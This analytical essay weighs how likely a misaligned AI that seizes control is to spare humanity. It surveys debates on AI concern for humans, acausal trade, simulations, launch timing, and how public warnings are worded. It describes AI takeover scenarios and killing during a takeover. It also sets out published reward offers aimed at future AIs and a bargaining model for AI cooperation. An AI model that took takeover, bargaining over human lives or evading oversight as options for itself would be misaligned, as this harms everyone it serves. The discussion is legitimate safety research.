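An AI might spare people for roughly four kinds of reasons: its own concern for them, payment from humans in other branches, trade with aliens, and suspicion that it is in a simulation. If these are independent and equally likely to be sufficient, extinction is at least 95% likely only if each has at most about a 1.3% chance of being sufficient. That is a very strong claim to make about four such different reasons.

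But the four reasons aren't independent. Three of them depend on someone else having built a superintelligence that shares their aims, or at least on powerful beings somewhere caring about creatures like us. If alignment is extremely hard for everyone, such beings are rare, and an AI that takes over here is also less likely to have picked up any concern for humans itself. An AI too impatient to wait a month for one of the reasons would also probably refuse to wait for any of the others.

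Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is so hard that each of the four has only a 2% chance of working, and an even chance that it is easier and each has a 40% chance. Within each case, treat them as independent. The chance that at least one works is

0.5 × (1 − 0.98⁴) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁴) ≈ 47%.

If we had ignored the connection and given each hope its average chance of 21%, we would have got 61%. The connection therefore matters a good deal, but it doesn't make the chance of survival negligible. The chance would be negligible only if we were nearly sure that we were in the first case.

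This makes a very high probability of extinction hard to justify. Suppose someone's own reasoning makes extinction 99% likely after a takeover, but they accept that it would be 25% likely if Greenblatt's reasoning were right. To report 95% overall, they would have to be about 95% sure that Greenblatt was wrong. If they were only 80% sure, they should report about 84%.

It can be reasonable to be 95% sure that an intelligent opponent is wrong. People are rightly that sure that a perpetual motion machine won't work, however clever its inventor, because physicists have tested the laws that rule it out. Predictions about whether a misaligned AI would spare humans lack that support, because they depend on untested theories of what superintelligences want.

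### Is caring about humans a narrow target?

Pessimists answer that ignorance about an AI's mind is itself a reason to expect the worst. Astral Codex Ten summarizes the argument by saying that value systems like ours are a tiny fraction of all possible ones, so an AI will probably end up with something else. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about how lottery balls will fall should still be almost certain that a particular ticket will lose.

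Christiano starts from the same ignorance but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he wrote that he knew of no really plausible model of AI psychology that would make us confident that an AI wouldn't care about humans even a little. He could imagine putting the chance that it would care at all as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

Neither number follows from ignorance alone. We can be confident about a lottery because we know how many tickets there are and that each is equally likely to win, but nobody has a comparable list of possible minds. Without one, the answer depends entirely on how we divide the possibilities. If we divide minds into those that care about humans and those that don't, and treat the two groups as equally likely, the chance that an AI cares about humans is 50%. Adding a third group for minds that want humans dead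 lowers it to 33%. If we instead list a thousand things an AI might want, including human welfare, and suppose that it wants only one, the chance is 0.1%.

Training is a better basis for estimating the probability, because it doesn't pick goals at random as a lottery would. Humans appear on nearly every page that a language model is trained on, and developers reward it for treating them well. Astral Codex Ten takes emergent misalignment as a sign that a model can move towards or away from "good by human standards" as a whole, so developers may not need to hit thousands of small targets separately.

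Soares replied to a similar point by separating the claims that human values are *complex* and that they are *fragile*, which people tend to conflate. He accepts that an AI may learn complex values if they are prominent in what it reads. Fragile here means that a superintelligence pursuing even a slightly wrong version of human values would lose most of the value of the future. An AI that learned what humans value would also learn many closely related concepts, such as what humans think they want and what they actually choose, and he saw little evidence that training would select the right one. He noted that monkeys are fairly good at spreading their genes without having any concept of doing so.

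The commenter Soares was answering thought this comparison was unfair, because monkeys can't understand genetics, whereas a language model already understands human values about as well as people do. Soares has long agreed that an AI would understand human values, but he doubts that it would care about them.

But many more AI goals are compatible with human survival than with a wonderful future. Most of the closely related goals Soares mentions would still include people staying alive, since nearly everyone wants that, says so and acts accordingly. For extinction to follow, the AI's goals must be very different from what people want, or it must want something so similar to humans that it prefers to replace them with it.

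That makes a prior of one in a thousand look too low for an AI trained on human writing, but it doesn't make 50% the natural starting point. We wouldn't give even odds that an AI cared about cathedrals or beetles just because we couldn't rule it out.

The choice of starting point matters so much because we have little evidence that could correct it. In the earlier illustration, a model breaks an order to protect other people. Suppose this is three times as likely if the model has real concern for them. Someone who began with a 1% chance of concern should move to about 3%, and someone who began at 50% should move to 75%. If we use these figures in the simpler model as the chance of a reason to spare people, the first person still thinks extinction is about 98% likely after a takeover, and the second about 42%. The first person would reach even odds that the AI cares only if the evidence were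 99 times as likely from an AI with real concern as from one without it. Good behaviour in tests can't be such strong evidence as long as an AI that merely wanted to pass would behave in much the same way.

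## What turns on the answer?

Most people who have argued about whether an AI would spare humans say the answer should change little about what anyone does. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt writes that you shouldn't act very differently if you expect a takeover to kill 25% of people rather than 90%, or if you think extinction is 10% likely rather than 90%. Christiano said he hadn't thought about the question much, partly because a chance of billions of deaths is unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%. Soares also thinks the question matters little compared with making the future of the universe wonderful. But the answer could matter much more to someone who cares mainly about people alive now.

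### Why 25% and 90% can lead to the same decisions

Suppose a policy would lower the chance of a takeover by one percentage point. On average, it would save 20 million lives if a takeover would kill 25% of the world's eight billion people, and 72 million if a takeover would kill 90%, either of which would justify an enormous effort.

A takeover would also cost humans their say over the future, however many survived it. Let w be the share of your concern that goes to that loss, with the rest going to the people alive at the time, and let d be the share of them who die. If we call the worst case 1, the badness of a takeover is

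w + (1 − w)d.

| Weight on the lost future (w) | Badness if 25% die | Badness if 90% die | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.993 | 0.999 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 0.625 | 0.95 | 1.5 |
| 0% | 0.25 | 0.90 | 3.6 |

Someone who cares almost entirely about the long-run future therefore has little reason to ask how many people would survive.

Wei Dai was puzzled when Christiano called a 50% chance that a misaligned AI kills everyone "practically as alarming" as a 95% chance. Dai thought the higher figure should be almost twice as alarming. Christiano replied that losing control of the future with a 50% chance of dying was about 70% as alarming as losing it with a 90% chance. That ratio implies a weight of about 30% on the lost future in the formula above. He added that such differences matter very little compared with whether people believe a takeover could happen at all. Someone whose estimate of a takeover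 rises from 1% to 20% should expect twenty times as many deaths, whereas raising the share of people a takeover is expected to kill from 25% to 90% multiplies expected deaths by less than four.

Another participant compared this to a house that might flood within the week. You would take much the same precautions whether the chance was 30% or 80%. That seems right for precautions that require little sacrifice, but less so for halting AI development for decades, which would require a lot.

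Saying that humans would survive could also reassure people more than it should. One commenter said that the wolves of 20,000 years ago would not have chosen a future in which people bred their descendants into dogs. Greenblatt replied that Shlegeris, whom the commenter was criticising, already thinks it would be very bad if AIs kept most people alive but controlled nearly all resources.

### Delaying AI or dying of old age

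Shulman thinks most people care much more about whether they and their loved ones will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Soares doubts this, and guesses that people who say so would realise on reflection that they were mistaken. If Shulman is right, many people will want to compare the risk from AI with the near-certainty of dying of old age without it. Dai worried for this reason that talk of AI kindness would make people complacent.

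Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes this comparison. He considers only the interests of people who are alive now, and sets aside future generations, aliens and simulations. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Let x be the chance that launching it kills everyone immediately. Launching it now then gives people longer lives on average than never launching it if

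(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%.

Bostrom concludes that the tolerable chance of *misaligned* superintelligence could be even higher, "plausibly as high as 100%", because it is far from certain that everyone would die, for which he cites Christiano and Greenblatt. He doesn't show the calculation, but here is a simple one. If half of humanity survived a takeover and the survivors lived another 80 years on average, the average for everyone would be 40 years, the same as without AI. If the survivors lived longer than that, even a takeover that was sure to happen would raise life expectancy.

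The result then depends on what the AI does for the survivors. If it shelters them but lets them age as usual, they live another 40 years, and the average falls to 20. A slightly caring AI would have to provide medicine as well as safety for a takeover to look better than old age. The medicine might take very few extra resources, but the AI would have to want to provide it.

In this simple model, the possibility of surviving a takeover raises the tolerable risk only from 97% to 100%. It can make a bigger difference to *when* people should want superintelligence. Bostrom also models a choice of launch date, in which safety work reduces the danger each year but people keep dying in the meantime. Without discounting later years of life, the best delay is

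t = (1/r) × ln[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ],

where p is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, r is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best delay is zero.

Suppose a launch today would have a 50% chance of leading to a takeover, and safety work lowers that chance by 5% of its current value each year. Bostrom notes that p can also stand for the expected share of people killed. We can also count years of life that survivors lose as part of p.

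| What a takeover would do | p | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| Kill everyone | 50% | About 9 years |
| Kill half, and leave the rest 40 more years | 49% | About 8½ years |
| Kill half, and give the rest 1,400 more years | 25% | None |

Someone who accepts this model should want to wait about nine years if a takeover would kill everyone, but not at all if half of humanity would survive and live very long lives. The number of survivors hardly matters if they live only a normal lifespan.

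The comparison also depends on a person's age. Suppose an 80-year-old expects to live another nine years and has an even chance of surviving a takeover. If she thinks only of her own lifespan, she should prefer the takeover to a world without AI as long as survivors would live more than another 18 years. At the same odds, a 20-year-old with 60 years left would need to expect more than 120. Bostrom thinks people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer earlier dates, although an old person might accept a delay for a grandchild's sake.

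Binder (2021) warns in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles with AI than is rational for humanity as a whole. Better safety techniques might therefore not always reduce the risk of catastrophe. Confidence that an AI would spare people could have a similar effect, because it would also make the gamble look safer to anyone considering it.

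### How far to trust the comparison

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests moving quickly towards superintelligence and then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment, when he thinks safety work would achieve most. He says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he adds in a preface to the forum version that choosing the best date overall would require considering other important factors.

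In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström still reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, and he calls arguing for faster AI development "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI may prevent him from reaching 65.

One critic objected that Bostrom's simple model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97% of people. Most people would be horrified by a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The critic thought Bostrom's gamble was even worse, because the surviving 3% could have children and rebuild, whereas the gamble would probably kill everyone.

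Bostrom replied that the model shows only when launching would raise life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. He added that there may be reasons to judge deliberately killing a random part of the population differently from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. This fairly answers the charge that he endorses mass killing. But the objection shows that a risk of extinction is worse than the same expected number of deaths without extinction, for anyone who cares even slightly about humanity continuing. They should therefore want to know the chance of extinction as well as the expected death toll.

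In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, someone defending the paper suggested treating concern for existing people as one part of a more complicated moral view. That seems the most sensible way to use the paper's calculations, because most people care about their own remaining years but also about other things.

### What should public warnings say?

If most people care mainly about who will die, it matters a great deal whether warnings are accurate about this. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Shulman noted that Yudkowsky had been telling podcast audiences that AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Shulman thought this was false, and that knowingly saying it anyway would be deceptive rhetoric to frighten people who care less about the far future. He compared it to climate activists falsely saying that missing the latest emissions target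 would soon kill 100% of humans.

He argued that Soares cares most about the far future, and that a warning of certain death is a convenient way to win over people who don't. He thought Soares should therefore check that claim as carefully as if it were inconvenient, but he wasn't accusing Soares of lying.

Soares denied that he was misleading anyone, since he expected people to die. He accepted that exotic kinds of survival were possible, such as aliens restoring people from stored scans, but he didn't think a warning had to mention them. He pointed out that most people say they believe in an afterlife, yet they still warn their friends about lethal dangers without adding that death may not be the end.

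This is a good defence of leaving aliens out of a warning. If an AI killed you and sold a scan of your brain a billion years later, "it will kill you" would be a fair description. But the defence doesn't cover Greenblatt's shelters, where people would keep living in their own bodies. A warning that omits the shelters is accurate only if Soares is right that they are very unlikely.

Dai suggested that "misaligned AI kills everyone because it doesn't care at all" might be a reasonable simplification for many audiences, since the full argument is complicated and confusing. Dai called it a "lie-to-children", but later regretted the phrase and said it wasn't meant to recommend telling such lies. Christiano answered that the simplified message was wrong, not too alarming. He left open whether people should ever tell adults such lies, but said they certainly shouldn't insist on them more strongly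 in an argument.

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi questions Soares's motives. Yudkowsky and Soares tell people that AI will very probably kill their children, yet one of Soares's objections to trading resources to AIs for mercy is that successful humans might have more fun with those resources. If that is his real reason, Matolcsi says, Soares should admit that he basically cares only about fulfilling humanity's cosmic potential and stop talking about the children. Soares had other objections, so this one may not have been decisive.

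Matolcsi thinks campaigners can still truthfully tell parents that there is a fairly large chance of their children dying, because a takeover could be very violent. He would rather campaigners emphasised the takeover, because he thinks people dislike the idea of AIs ruling over them, and because the claim that AIs will take over is easier to defend than the claim that everyone will die. A commenter who worked for a funder of AI safety research suggested saying that if anyone builds superintelligence under current conditions, "probably everyone dies (or is severely disempowered)". This wording is less memorable than the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but Greenblatt could agree with it if he thought a takeover was likely.

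The dispute also strains relations among people who want to prevent a takeover. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, was annoyed that people would see claims he strongly disagreed with as the views of a movement he belonged to. Being honest seemed to require disagreeing in public and distancing himself from the people making those claims, which he thought would be bad for everyone. He compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides do worse by acting separately than by cooperating.

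Ngo proposed that each side rely less on beliefs the other rejects. Some signatories of a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI presumably believe in God, he said, and he was happy to work with them as long as they didn't argue that AI safety matters because God exists. Another participant saw no need for a deal, and argued that allies should share principles about ethics and evidence and say so when they disagree about conclusions. Disagreeing openly would be easier if the public message were about takeover, which both sides agree would be a disaster.

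### Could people improve their chances in advance?

Christiano thinks that bargains of the kind an AI might make with distant civilisations are more important than its own kindness as reasons for it to spare people. If so, promises that humans make now could help. Matolcsi has publicly promised that, if he lives to see a good future, he will put a lot of his own resources into rewarding AIs that spare humans in simulated takeovers. He also published his prices, so that a future AI could read them:

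- Ten planets for leaving people alone on Earth, minus a deduction in proportion to how many the AI killed while taking over.
- Two planets if it permanently leaves at least some humans alive and free.
- Two planets if it kills everyone physically but runs their uploads, provided the uploads are conscious.
- Up to ten more for improvements to the Earth that he would approve of and its inhabitants wouldn't really mind.

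The deduction gives the AI a reason to avoid killing people during the takeover, when caring slightly about humans would do little to restrain it. But if the AI thought killing people would noticeably raise its chance of winning, it might still do so and accept a lower reward. Matolcsi himself warns against complacency. Even if the plan worked, humanity would keep one planet and lose the rest of the reachable universe.

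A commenter on Soares's 2023 post said that relying on helpful aliens is what people do once they have no hope of solving the problem itself. That is a strong objection to planning around such rescues, but not to making a promise, since writing one takes only an afternoon.

Promises could also help *before* a takeover, by giving a misaligned AI a reason not to join one. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes that humans promise a large reward, payable once they have solved alignment, to AIs that cooperated when they could have helped other AIs win. Let a takeover be worth 1 to the AI, the promised reward c, and a human victory without any reward 0. If humans have a chance p of winning even when the AI works against them, and its cooperation would raise that chance by Δ, it should cooperate if

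cp > (1 − c)Δ.

If p is 50% and the AI can change the odds by only one percentage point, a reward worth 2% of a takeover is enough. If p is 10% and it can change them by 80 points, the reward must be worth about 89% of a takeover. The offer is therefore much more useful for an AI that can't take over by itself. It would also do little for people after a takeover, because the humans who promised the reward could no longer deliver it.

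The proposal admits that humans might not want to spend resources on paperclips once they had won. It suggests setting money aside and immediately paying AIs that reveal they are misaligned, which would give later AIs some evidence that humans keep their word. It also warns against relying on the scheme, and guesses that the scheme is 100 to 1,000 times less important than aligning AI.

A promise from the AI would be worth much less. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on their book's website, that an AI is unlikely to have anything like a human sense of honour. Once it became a superintelligence, people could not punish it for breaking its word. People who gave an AI power in return for a promise of good treatment would therefore still be depending on its kindness.

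Developers might also try to influence what kind of AI takes over if their other precautions fail. One commenter suggested training AIs to be patient, because an impatient AI might be unwilling to wait even a month to save people. But Greenblatt thinks impatient AIs are less likely to take over. Making AIs more patient could therefore improve people's chances of surviving a takeover but also make a takeover more likely.
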